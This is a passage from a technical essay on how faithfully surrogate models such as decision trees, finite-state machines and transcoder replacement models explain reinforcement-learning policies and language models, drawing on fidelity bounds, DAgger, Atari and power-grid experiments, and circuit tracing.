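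Researchers can therefore learn more by counting whole episodes. They run the network, look up the tree's choice in each state along the way, and record the share of episodes with at least one disagreement. This share estimates $\rho$ directly, and the bound $p_{\pi} \leq p_{\hat{\pi}} + \rho$ is never weaker than the one with $H\varepsilon$. If 299 independent episodes pass without a disagreement, the researchers can be 95% confident that $\rho$ is below 1%. Foster and colleagues show that $\rho$ also limits differences in return. If the return always lies between 0 and $R$, the tree's average return is at most $R\rho$ below the network's. With returns between 0 and 100 and a disagreement in 1% of episodes, the tree's average return is at most one point lower.

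Both bounds count every disagreement as potentially fatal. Many are harmless, but fidelity alone can't justify a tighter bound. For example, a robot might need 100 steps to cross a narrow bridge, with a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step that the sun dazzles its camera and the network steers it off the edge. The tree always goes straight ahead. Its fidelity is 99.99% and it never falls, so someone who judged the network by the tree would miss all of the network's falls, which happen in about 1% of crossings.

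### States missing from the sample

A fidelity of 99.99% is also hard to establish. Suppose a tree agrees with the network on all 20,000 held-out pairs, the number Farooq and Iqbal used, and suppose the pairs are independent. The researchers can be 95% confident only that the disagreement rate is below about 0.015%, which still allows an added risk of 1.5 percentage points over 100 steps. They would need about 30,000 pairs without a disagreement to lower that limit to 1 percentage point.

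Rare situations can be missing from the sample altogether. If a type of state occurs once in 100,000 steps on average, the probability that 20,000 independent samples contain no example of it is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{20{,}000} \approx e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82.$$

The tree's choice in this state does not affect the measured fidelity in those 82% of cases. Even a set of 100,000 pairs for fitting the tree would contain no example of the state 37% of the time. The researchers would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Yet a fleet of robots that together take a million steps a day would meet the state about ten times in that day.

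The samples usually aren't independent, which makes them more likely to miss a rare state. Successive states in an episode resemble each other, and 20,000 pairs could come from as few as 100 episodes of 200 steps. If the rare state always lasts for five steps at a time, it has to begin only once in 500,000 steps to have the same overall frequency. A continuous recording of 20,000 steps would then miss it about 96% of the time.

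If the tree is wrong only in this type of state, the horizon bound limits the added risk over 100 steps to at most 0.1 percentage points. That may be acceptable if the risk is a late delivery, but not if it is an aircraft failure. The bound no longer applies if the frequencies of states change. For example, a faulty lamp may be a one-in-100,000 event when a building is new but become common ten years later.

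### When the surrogate chooses the actions

People sometimes run a surrogate on its own, as Bewley and Lawry did when they used their tree to simulate a spacecraft's landings. After its first disagreement with the network, the surrogate may be in a state the network would never have reached, and its actions there don't show how the network would act.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes two video games in which a controller trained to copy a teacher failed in situations the teacher rarely or never got into. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a simple controller learned to copy a human player's steering. The player's laps were mostly very similar and gave the controller few chances to learn how to recover from its own mistakes, so recording more laps did not make it fall off less often.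 In a version of Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller trained to copy it often ended up right against the obstacle, where it had no example to follow, and got stuck.

Errors can therefore multiply. Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states the teacher reaches, and then acts by itself for $T$ steps. It leaves the teacher's path with probability at most $T\varepsilon$ and may make a mistake at every step afterwards, so the expected number of mistakes can reach $T^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and a fidelity of 99.99%, this allows up to one mistake per episode on average, compared with 0.01 along the teacher's path. The increase is smaller when a student's choices have little effect on its next input. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words,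 in which its guess at one letter was only a small part of the input for the next. Letting it learn from its own guesses raised its accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

To address this problem, DAgger also trains the student on states that the student itself reaches. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. In theory, if mistakes are easy to recover from, the student's extra cost grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. It is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement rate in the student's own states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

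This guarantee is useful only if some student of the permitted kind can copy the teacher well in the states that DAgger collects. Foster and colleagues show that even plain behaviour cloning can avoid the extra errors of long episodes if an exact copy is possible and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a student for giving the teacher's action a low probability. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, students with the same network architecture as their teachers did no worse when episodes were longer.

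A tree small enough to read usually can't copy a neural network exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study students with this limitation and measure error as a distance between the episodes that student and teacher produce. They prove that any training method that adds up errors step by step, even one that lets the student act, has a worst case in which this error exceeds that of the best available student by a factor proportional to the length of the episode. They mention distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as one situation where the problem may arise. Another method avoids the factor in principle, but takes too much computation to be practical.

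Another problem with the DAgger guarantee is that it only limits how much worse the tree can perform than the network. Someone who judges the network by its tree needs a limit on how much worse the network can perform than the tree. In the bridge example, the tree easily satisfies the guarantee because it performs better than the network. The bound with $\rho$ limits the difference in both directions.

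A student may even perform well because it fails to copy its teacher. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first action follows a complicated random pattern. DAgger never learns this pattern, but it learns to correct a wrong first action at the second step, so the student's average return exactly matches the teacher's. The student is therefore a good replacement for the teacher but useless as an explanation of the teacher's first action.

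Researchers have to measure the disagreement rate for the horizon bound on new episodes, because the data that DAgger collects combine states reached by the teacher with states reached by every earlier student. Fidelity on this mixture doesn't measure fidelity on the network's episodes or on the finished tree's. In the Mario game, early students got stuck in the same places, and Ross and colleagues suspect that the many near-identical states from these episodes slightly worsened the final result.

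DAgger also can't help with states that neither the teacher nor any of the students reaches. Foster and colleagues give an example with two candidate policies, either of which might be the teacher's, and one state that would reveal which it is. Neither the teacher nor DAgger goes there, so DAgger may need many episodes to find the right policy. An algorithm that goes there on purpose needs only a few. For the hospital robot, a blocked corridor with a dead lamp is such a state. If the lamp never fails while the researchers collect data, more rounds of DAgger won't reveal whether the network responds to the lamp or to the obstruction, but switching the lamp off once while A is blocked would.

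## How closely surrogates match policies in experiments

A surrogate needs a fidelity of about 99.99% for the horizon bound to be useful over 100 steps, and surrogates in published experiments fall well short of this. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees, at 97.9%, match their policies more closely than most. Many studies don't report fidelity. They instead report the return that the surrogate earns when it acts on its own, which is often a misleading substitute.

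### Fidelity and return side by side

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to manage a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The network chooses among 219 actions that change how the grid is connected, which can draw current away from an overloaded line. They then fitted two surrogates to the network's choices: a decision tree of depth 18 with 100 leaves, and a random forest of 100 trees that vote on the action. The tree picked the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. For the forest, the figures were 63.3% and 93.8%.

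The top-three figure may overstate the surrogate's fidelity, because the network relies heavily on a few actions. In the recorded states, it chose one action about 2,700 times and another about 1,540 times, so a surrogate that named only these two could score well without following the network's decisions closely. The 78.3% figure has a similar weakness. The largest leaf that Dmitruka and Freivalds show covers 89.6% of the samples and always predicts the most common action. If it covers the same share of test states, the rest of the tree can account for at most 10.4 points of the agreement, and a surrogate that always predicted that action would match the network at least 68% of the time.

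*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) turned networks for ten standard control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. It compared their returns but not their actions. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) measured agreement and win rate in battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) copied a network that balances a pole on a moving cart.

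| Study and task | Surrogate | Fidelity | Return of surrogate | Return of policy | States tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitruka and Freivalds: power grid | Tree, 100 leaves | 78.3% | 5,584 | 4,530 | Fidelity: states with a line above 85% of its limit. Return: 100 held-out episodes |
| Same | Forest, 100 trees | 63.3% | 5,581 | 4,530 | Same |
| Ringer and Tokic: HalfCheetah (running robot) | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | Not reported | 5,023 | 8,898 | Each model's own episodes |
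| Same: Walker2d (walking robot) | Same | Not reported | 1,815 | 3,917 | Same |
| Same: LunarLander (spacecraft) | Same | Not reported | 233 | 149 | Same |
| Same: Swimmer (swimming robot) | Same | Not reported | 355 | 355 | Same |
| Liu and colleagues: StarCraft II, 3 against 3 | Tree, trained for fidelity | 89.3% | 87.7% wins | Not given | Fidelity: states the policy reaches. Wins: surrogate's own games |
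| Same: 8 against 8 | Tree, VIPER method | 76.5% | 0.7% wins | Not given | Same |
| Same: 8 against 8 | Support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% wins | Not given | Same |
| Al-Tamari and Kadour: pole on a cart | Tree, depth 7 | Chart only | 1,000 | 1,000 | Fidelity: recorded states. Return: 50 episodes |

### Why return cannot stand in for fidelity

On LunarLander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. That is a good reason to use the tree to land the spacecraft, but someone who reads it to understand the network will be studying a policy that performs better than the network's. An exact copy would earn the same average return, so unless the 84-point gap is due to chance in the test episodes, the tree does something the network doesn't do. On HalfCheetah, the tree earns 44% less than the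 network.

A difference in return shows the least that two policies could have disagreed. In the power-grid study, the network kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 37 of 100 episodes and the tree did so in 59, so the two must have acted differently in at least 22 episodes. Equal returns don't limit how much two policies disagree, because they can earn the same reward in different ways.

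The pole-balancing tree is an example. Al-Tamari and Kadour made closed-loop success their primary measure, meaning how often the tree balances the pole for 1,000 steps when it controls the cart itself. It succeeded in all 50 test episodes, as the network did in its own evaluation. But the network holds the pole almost upright with smooth adjustments, whereas the tree has only a limited set of force levels. It keeps reversing the force, so the pole swings back and forth between two angles. They warn that this could cause severe wear in a real machine. An engineer who had seen only the tree would expect the network to cause the same wear. (They put the swing at about 0.5 radians each way but also give 0.209 radians as the point of failure, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

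The tree's explanations also depend partly on its designers' choices. Al-Tamari and Kadour gave it an extra input, "pole urgency", which is the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity. This lets a shallow tree make distinctions that would otherwise take many tests. The network didn't receive this input, and the tree's use of it doesn't show that the network computes anything similar.

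In the StarCraft battles with eight units on each side, a surrogate's agreement with the policy was a poor guide to its win rate, and vice versa. Two surrogates agreed with the policy almost equally often, at 76.5% and 76.9%, but one won 0.7% of its games and the other 78.8%. The surrogate with the highest agreement, a tree at 79.1%, won 24.0%. The outcome of a battle may depend on just a few decisions.

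The power-grid forest shows the same thing with a better-documented policy. The forest agreed with the network 15 percentage points less often than the tree did, but earned practically the same return. Over the 100 episodes, the tree kept the grid running for 472,802 steps and the forest for 472,804. The two surrogates probably ran the grid in much the same way and differed mainly in states that only the network reached.

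Both surrogates may have outperformed the network partly because they left out its randomness. The network assigns a probability to each action, and Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that it sometimes samples a poor action when several have similar probabilities. The surrogates always output the same action in a given state. Dmitruka and Freivalds also describe the network as only partly trained, so longer training might have removed the surrogates' advantage.

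The researchers also compared which inputs the models relied on. They used permutation importance, which measures how much a model's results change when the values of one input are shuffled. By this measure, the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while both surrogates relied mainly on which equipment was connected to which busbar. Such scores are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, because a model can get the same information from either one. Still, an operator who read the tree would conclude that the network relied mainly on connections, when the better evidence suggests it relied on line loads.

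### Rules that improve the policy

*ORCAID* divides the possible states into regions and gives each region a linear formula for the action. On a continuous version of Mountain Car, two such rules achieved as high a return as the network. But across nine control tasks, copying the network's actions more accurately did not always lead to a higher return, because small deviations can build up over an episode.

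The rules also helped find faults in the network. Many control tasks are symmetrical, so a sensible action in one situation should have a counterpart in the mirror image of that situation. The test reverses the sign of one or more features in a rule's conditions, then uses the rule's formula instead of the network in the resulting mirrored region. The network still decides everywhere else. If the return rises by a statistically significant amount, the network was acting poorly in the mirrored region.

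The largest improvement on LunarLander was 8.2%. On another pole-balancing task it was 18%, although only three of nine runs improved. In the swimming task, one original rule covers states in which the swimmer's body is folded and pushing itself forward. Mirroring the angle of one joint gives the same posture on the other side, and an improvement in that posture would suggest that the network has not fully learned the symmetry.

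These gains are evidence about whether the policy is correct, but they don't show that the surrogate describes it, because a rule can improve a policy only where it prescribes something the policy doesn't already do. The rules that improved the policy were mirrored versions of the surrogate's rules, and generating them did not require an accurate surrogate. In several tasks, a model with only two regions was enough to find a weakness.

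Return also influences which surrogate is kept. *ORCAID* refits its model on states where the model's actions differ greatly from the network's, but discards the new version if it earns a lower return than the old one. The method could therefore reject a version that copies the network's mistakes more accurately and keep one that avoids them.

### Why copies fall short

A surrogate may copy a policy poorly because it is too small, but size can't be the whole explanation. Ringer and Tokic think their trees probably did so badly on HalfCheetah and Walker2d because 1,024 leaves were too few. But the power-grid forest, with 190,628 nodes, agreed with the network less often than the 199-node tree did.

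Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that their training data caused the difference between the small tree and the forest. For each state they drew three actions at random from the network's probabilities, so the same state could be labeled with three different actions, but the fidelity test counted only the network's most probable action as correct. They think the small tree learned the dominant actions, while the forest blended the contradictory examples. Recording the most probable action, or the probabilities themselves, would remove the contradictions.

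Even consistent data may not be enough for a surrogate to match a policy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled image classifiers into students that could have matched them exactly, including some with the same design as their teachers. The students still disagreed with their teachers on a surprising share of new images, because training failed to find the exact match. Students that started with weights close to the teacher's matched it much better than those that started with random weights. The choice of training images also affected the match, and a closer match did not always make the student more accurate.

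The later success of Foster and colleagues' same-architecture students doesn't contradict this, because it concerned the return they earned rather than how well they matched actions. A tree faces further difficulties because it cannot start from the network's weights, and CART can miss a better tree of the same size because it never revises a test.

Some policies are also easier to copy than others. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* (2024), Green and Sheppard tested whether this depends on the policy's robustness, meaning how well it performs when its observations contain noise. Their surrogates were linear model U-trees, which have a linear formula in each leaf that predicts the network's Q-values. Each surrogate has one tree per action and takes the action with the highest prediction. For each of three control tasks, Green and Sheppard saved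 two versions of a network that had reached the same target score, one trained for at least 1,000 episodes longer than the other. They measured how far each version's performance fell when they added noise to its observations, and fitted separate trees to the two versions.

The trees usually scored closer to the network when the network was more robust. Green and Sheppard had expected this because a copy always introduces small errors, and a robust policy can absorb them. But the scores may be closer only because a robust policy loses less when the copy gets an action wrong, even if the copy gets no more actions right. Green and Sheppard also found that pruning the finished trees brought their predicted Q-values closer to the network's or made little difference, but had mixed effects on scores.

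### Matches that fail in new conditions

A surrogate can match its policy under training conditions but diverge from it when conditions change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks such as matching brackets and completing computer code. They simplified the networks' internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar values. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on inputs like those in training than on inputs that differed systematically, such as more deeply nested brackets. The simplified versions sometimes failed on new inputs that the originals handled, and sometimes did better than the originals.

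The simplified transformers were not policies, but they kept much of the original network and still diverged from it. This is worrying for trees, because a tree fitted only to a network's outputs is even less constrained to match that network when conditions change.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar problem with networks that predict a number. He measured fidelity as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's predictions that a linear surrogate reproduces:

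$$R^2(f, g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

Here $f$ is the network and $g$ is the surrogate. A fidelity of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always giving the average prediction. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 both within that range and among the highest incomes. The network predicted actual prices better than the surrogate within the range, but worse among the highest incomes. Anyone monitoring only fidelity would have missed this reversal. Among the lowest incomes, fidelity fell to 0.29, which would have been a warning.

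A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss what makes a network accurate. On medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate reached a fidelity of 0.92. When he scored the models on the actual costs, the network's $R^2$ was 0.87 and the surrogate's was 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78. The network's advantage over this linear model came from non-linear patterns, and the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate missed was enough to contain them.

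That gap looks a little too large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the data on which Eshbaugh scored them, the fall from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that a linear formula could correct most of the network's errors and raise its score from 0.87 to 0.98. Insurance costs are unlikely to be that predictable, so part of the gap may come from how he fitted the surrogate or divided the data. Whatever the exact numbers, a score against the network's predictions measures something different from a score against the actual costs.

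### What researchers measure

The survey by Milani and colleagues treats fidelity and performance as separate criteria, and *ORCAID* uses the same terms and reports both. Other studies report only performance. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 distilled policies, including linear formulas, trees and small networks. They measured each policy's return, memory size and time to compute an action, but did not report how often the distilled policies agreed with the original networks. The distilled policies almost always matched the networks' returns on classic control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games.

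This is a reasonable way to evaluate a policy meant to replace the network, which is largely how Kohler and colleagues treat theirs. It is misleading when someone presents the same policy as an explanation of the network.

Ringer and Tokic prune a tree by removing the nodes it visits least often, running the smaller tree, and keeping the change if the return has not fallen too far. They record every accepted change and its effect on the return so that others can audit the process, but the method includes no check of whether the smaller tree is still a good copy of the network. Seldom-visited nodes are also the ones that handle rare states. The method keeps such a node if removing it clearly hurts the return, but it can only detect this if the states the node handles come up often enough in the test episodes.

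Liu and colleagues argue that the bias towards return starts during fitting. VIPER is the variant of DAgger that gives more weight to states where a wrong action could reduce the return most. Their criticism goes slightly too far, because VIPER's loss still reaches zero only when the tree and policy agree in every state where a wrong action would reduce the return. But a small tree can't match the policy everywhere, so VIPER favours trees whose errors fall in states where the choice of action matters little for the return. A reader may want an explanation for those states as well.

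Their alternative subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return when it evaluates a surrogate:

$$R = U - \eta\,\big(\pi(a|s) - \hat{\pi}(a|s)\big)^2$$

Here $U$ is the return, $\pi(a|s)$ and $\hat{\pi}(a|s)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the surrogate give to an action, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In battles of three against three, trees trained this way agreed with the policy 89.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for DAgger and 66.0% for VIPER. In battles of eight against eight the improvement was small, with 79.1% agreement compared with 76.7% and 76.5% for the other two methods. Replacing the tree with a support vector machine, which separates actions by boundaries in the space of all inputs, could raise the win rate much further, but such a model is harder to read than a short list of tests.

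Liu and colleagues also rank methods by the average of agreement and normalised return. A surrogate can do well on this average by playing well while copying the policy badly, which is the fault they set out to correct. They acknowledge that their method treats a surrogate as equivalent to the policy if the two behave alike over a finite number of games, because it has no access to the policy's internal process.

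### Training a readable policy directly

Researchers can avoid using a surrogate by training a decision tree with reinforcement learning and letting it choose the actions. There is then no separate policy for the tree to mismatch. The tests on the path to a leaf are the ones that determined the action, so the explanation is also faithful.

Decision trees are hard to train the way neural networks are, through many small adjustments, because a tree's action jumps when a feature crosses a threshold. Some methods therefore train a smoother model and convert it to a tree afterwards, which can lower its return. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYMPOL, a method that adjusts the thresholds and actions of an ordinary decision tree during reinforcement learning, so no conversion is needed. SYMPOL's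 trees did better overall than those of other tree-based methods and matched a neural network on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but they remained far behind the network on LunarLander.

Results for other methods also vary by task. Al-Tamari and Kadour cite a 2024 method by Vos and Verwer, which also optimises trees directly, as evidence that trees can match neural networks. Kohler and colleagues found that small distilled programs could solve the Atari game Pong, whose state they described with 20 numbers, but none of their programs solved Seaquest, whose state they described with 180. On Walker2d, Ringer and Tokic's tree earned 54% less return than the network. Kohler's programs and Ringer and Tokic's tree were distilled, and direct training might do better or worse.

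A readable policy can also be wrong, and a policy large enough for its task may no longer be readable. Dmitruka and Freivalds's 100-leaf power-grid tree briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit during an episode it completed successfully. They consider the tree a candidate for advising operators or even running the grid, but recommend separate safety checks on its actions and a conservative fallback for unfamiliar situations.

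## Tests of whether the surrogate gives the policy's real reasons

Unlike fidelity scores, an intervention test can show whether a network responds to the warning lamp at corridor A or to the obstruction. The researcher takes a state, changes only the feature that the surrogate gives as the reason, and checks whether the policy's action changes as the surrogate predicts. The surrogate tree attributes the hospital robot's detour through corridor B to the obstruction in A, so the researcher clears the corridor and leaves the lamp on. The tree now predicts that the robot will take A. If the robot still takes B, the obstruction was not the reason, or not the only one.

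### What a pass and a failure show

The network could have learned any one of four rules, all of which produce the same actions in training, where the lamp is on exactly when A is blocked. The researcher starts with A blocked and the lamp on, so the robot takes B. The researcher then unblocks A, turns off the lamp, or does both.

| The network takes B if | Corridor cleared | Lamp switched off | Both changes |
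|---|---|---|---|
| A is blocked | A | B | A |
| The lamp is on | B | A | A |
| A is blocked and the lamp is on | A | A | A |
| A is blocked or the lamp is on | B | B | A |

Passing this test shows that the obstruction affects the choice in this state, but not that the tree is complete. The tree omits the lamp, but it would still pass if the network needed both the obstruction and the lamp condition to avoid corridor A, because the network would still switch to corridor A when the researcher cleared it.

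The result is harder to interpret when changing a feature has no effect. If either of two conditions is enough to produce the network's output and both are present, removing just one changes nothing, and a researcher who tested only single changes would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither feature. Such redundancy is common. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) describes tests that switched off features one at a time in surrogates of two small language models, and most of the features had no measurable effect.

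A pass also means little if the policy changes its action after almost any disturbance. As a control, the researcher therefore needs to change features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant and check that the action stays the same. When a change does alter the action, the new action should also match the one the surrogate predicts.

### An intervention test on Atari agents

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, ran a test of this kind on networks that play 13 Atari games from pixels alone. To make the surrogate readable, they grouped adjacent pixels of the same colour into sprites, such as a ball or a paddle, and described each frame by the sprites' positions, velocities and appearance. They then fitted a decision tree to predict the network's action from this description.

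They recorded 25 episodes per game, each starting with the player idle for a different number of steps, from 0 to 24. In cross-validation, where they repeatedly fitted the tree to four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, fidelity ranged from 74.1% to 98.7%. For the second test, they recorded five new episodes with 25 to 29 idle steps. The trees did better on these than in cross-validation in eight of the 13 games, so the new episodes were probably not very different from the old ones. In a harder version, the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the network chose. Fidelity in cross-validation then ranged from 66.2% to 91.8%.

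Sieusahai and Guzdial warn that a surrogate with high fidelity may still be "getting the right answer for the wrong reason". They couldn't compare a tree's tests directly with a network's weights, so they looked for changes to the game state that should matter to the network if the surrogate was right. To find these changes, they replaced the single tree with an ensemble of 100 trees. They ranked the sprites in a state by Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features, and took the top 10%. They generated 800 altered versions of the state by replacing these sprites' values with values from other recorded states, and kept the version that most reduced the ensemble's support for its original action. They then showed that version to the network.

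The network changed its action in 72% of cases on average. Results for six of the games show that this figure has little to do with fidelity.

| Game | Fidelity, cross-validation | Fidelity, new episodes | Network changed its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 95.7% | 95.7% | 40.6% |
| Gopher | 93.5% | 98.1% | 46.8% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 99.5% | 70.0% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 58.0% | 86.0% |
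| Pong | 90.3% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0% | 97.4% | 94.6% |

Sieusahai and Guzdial conclude that the surrogates identify the important features even in complex games such as Boxing, where they predict actions less well. That may be so, but they report no control. If changing unimportant sprites also altered the Boxing network's action 80% of the time, the 86% for important sprites would mean very little. They also counted any change of action as a success, whether or not the surrogate predicted the new action. They tested the ensemble, although the readable explanation is the single tree. They argue that this makes no difference because the two had similar fidelity, but a surrogate can predict actions well for the wrong reasons, so similar fidelity does not support that conclusion.

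In Asterix, the surrogate matched the network's action in more than 95% of states, but changing what the surrogate treated as most important left the network's action unchanged more than half the time. Either the network relies on something else, or several things are each enough to produce the same action.

### Plausible explanations that turned out wrong

Some policies have a memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned such policies into finite-state machines. They compressed the memory and the observations into a limited set of codes, ran the network, and recorded which code followed which. They then used a standard algorithm to reduce the machine to the smallest one with the same behaviour.

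Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that this last step, which shrinks the machines, made them misleading. The algorithm preserves a machine's behaviour but not the meaning of its states. In the paddle-and-ball game Pong, it reduced a machine from 384 states to four, and frames from different moments of play ended up in the same state. Anyone trying to interpret that state would be looking for a purpose it didn't have.

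So they went back to the large machines and looked for decision points, the states in which the next step depends on what the policy observes. The Pong machine had one important decision point, at the start of each round, where it selected one of three sequences of moves. The selection depended on the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds, so the frames that led to different selections were almost identical. A map of the most influential pixels highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which made this look like sensible play.

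Danesh and colleagues then removed the branches at one decision point at a time, making each removal permanent if the score did not fall noticeably. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine had 102 decision points, and it still scored 1,820 points when it played a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen. A fixed sequence worked because the games ran without randomness. In a lunar landing task with random variation, 184 of 195 decision points remained.

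An ordinary intervention test would not have revealed this. If a researcher had shifted the ball slightly at the start of a round, the Pong machine would have chosen another sequence, so an explanation citing the ball's position would have passed. The ball's position did affect the choice, but the choice made no difference to the score. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who picks between two equally good routes based on whether the temperature is odd or even. Nobody fitted a decision tree to these policies, but one would probably have contained many tests on the ball and the paddles, and readers would have mistaken them for strategy.

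Another Pong agent used the screen but largely ignored the ball, relying instead on the vertical positions of the paddles. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) trained agents that first convert the screen into objects and relations, such as the distance between the two paddles, and then choose an action from these alone. They found that the computer opponent in Pong follows the ball's height with a small delay. Because the ball flickers, the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide to the ball's height than the ball itself.

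*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue, and would therefore play badly against humans. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found the same flaw in a separate version of the game, where the agents won by the maximum score of 21.

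Someone fitting a tree to an ordinary network with this shortcut might leave the opponent's paddle out of the tree's features, thinking of Pong as a game about a ball. The network would then appear from the tree to follow the ball, and the tree's fidelity could still be high because the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height. To separate the two heights, Delfosse and colleagues created a version of the game in which the opponent stops moving after returning the ball.

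In CoinRun, the two candidate reasons for the agent's behavior are the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so both goals led to the same behavior. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but often missed the coin and ran to the end.

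The experiment did not include a surrogate, but we can easily guess what one fitted to the training levels would have shown. As with the lamp and the obstruction, a tree could use either the distance to the coin or the distance to the wall, and a designer who knew the scoring rule would probably give it the distance to the coin. A tree might also contain only the rule "move right, and jump if there is an obstacle ahead". That rule is accurate, but most readers would still infer that the agent is heading for the coin. Moving the coin is the intervention that tests this belief, and the agent fails the test.

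Fairly little variation in training removes the ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. A surrogate fitted to those agents' episodes would also have had data in which the coin and the wall were in different places.

### Replacement models for language models

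The largest surrogates of this kind now explain language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes it at each position. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, build a "replacement model" by replacing the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network, trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using only a few active features at a time. People can often name what a feature responds to, such as numbers that end in 6.

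Unlike CART, this method uses the network's internal activations, since the transcoder has to match the MLP output at every layer. The match is far from complete. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a much smaller model, but on different prompts, so the figures aren't comparable.

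To explain an output, the researchers build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They add the transcoder's error back to each MLP reconstruction and fix the attention pattern at its original values. The replacement model's output then matches the original model's exactly, but only on that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. One could give a tree 100% fidelity in the same way, by attaching a correction for every recorded state where it disagrees with the policy, but the corrections would explain nothing.

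The error terms therefore stand for the part of the computation that the features don't capture. For example, when a user disguises a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and the model refuses, the diagram of the computation contains almost nothing but error terms for the scrambled words, so nobody can trace what triggered the refusal. Holding the attention pattern fixed hides other steps. When a model picks "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the diagram shows that it answered B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it recognised the correct date. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extends the method to attention.

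The diagram describes the replacement, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by intervening on the original model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 + 59, the diagram has one path that computes the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed and the rough size stayed the same, as expected from the diagram. The 8 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the 9 in 59 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

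Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the diagrams had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing a feature from the original model, which is decent evidence for individual links. For the local replacement model as a whole, the effects of an intervention resembled those in the original model after one layer but diverged increasingly in later layers. The researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the surrogate more likely to pass.

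Matching every layer does not force the transcoder to compute things the same way. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the original network computes absolute values, which takes two simple units per number:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

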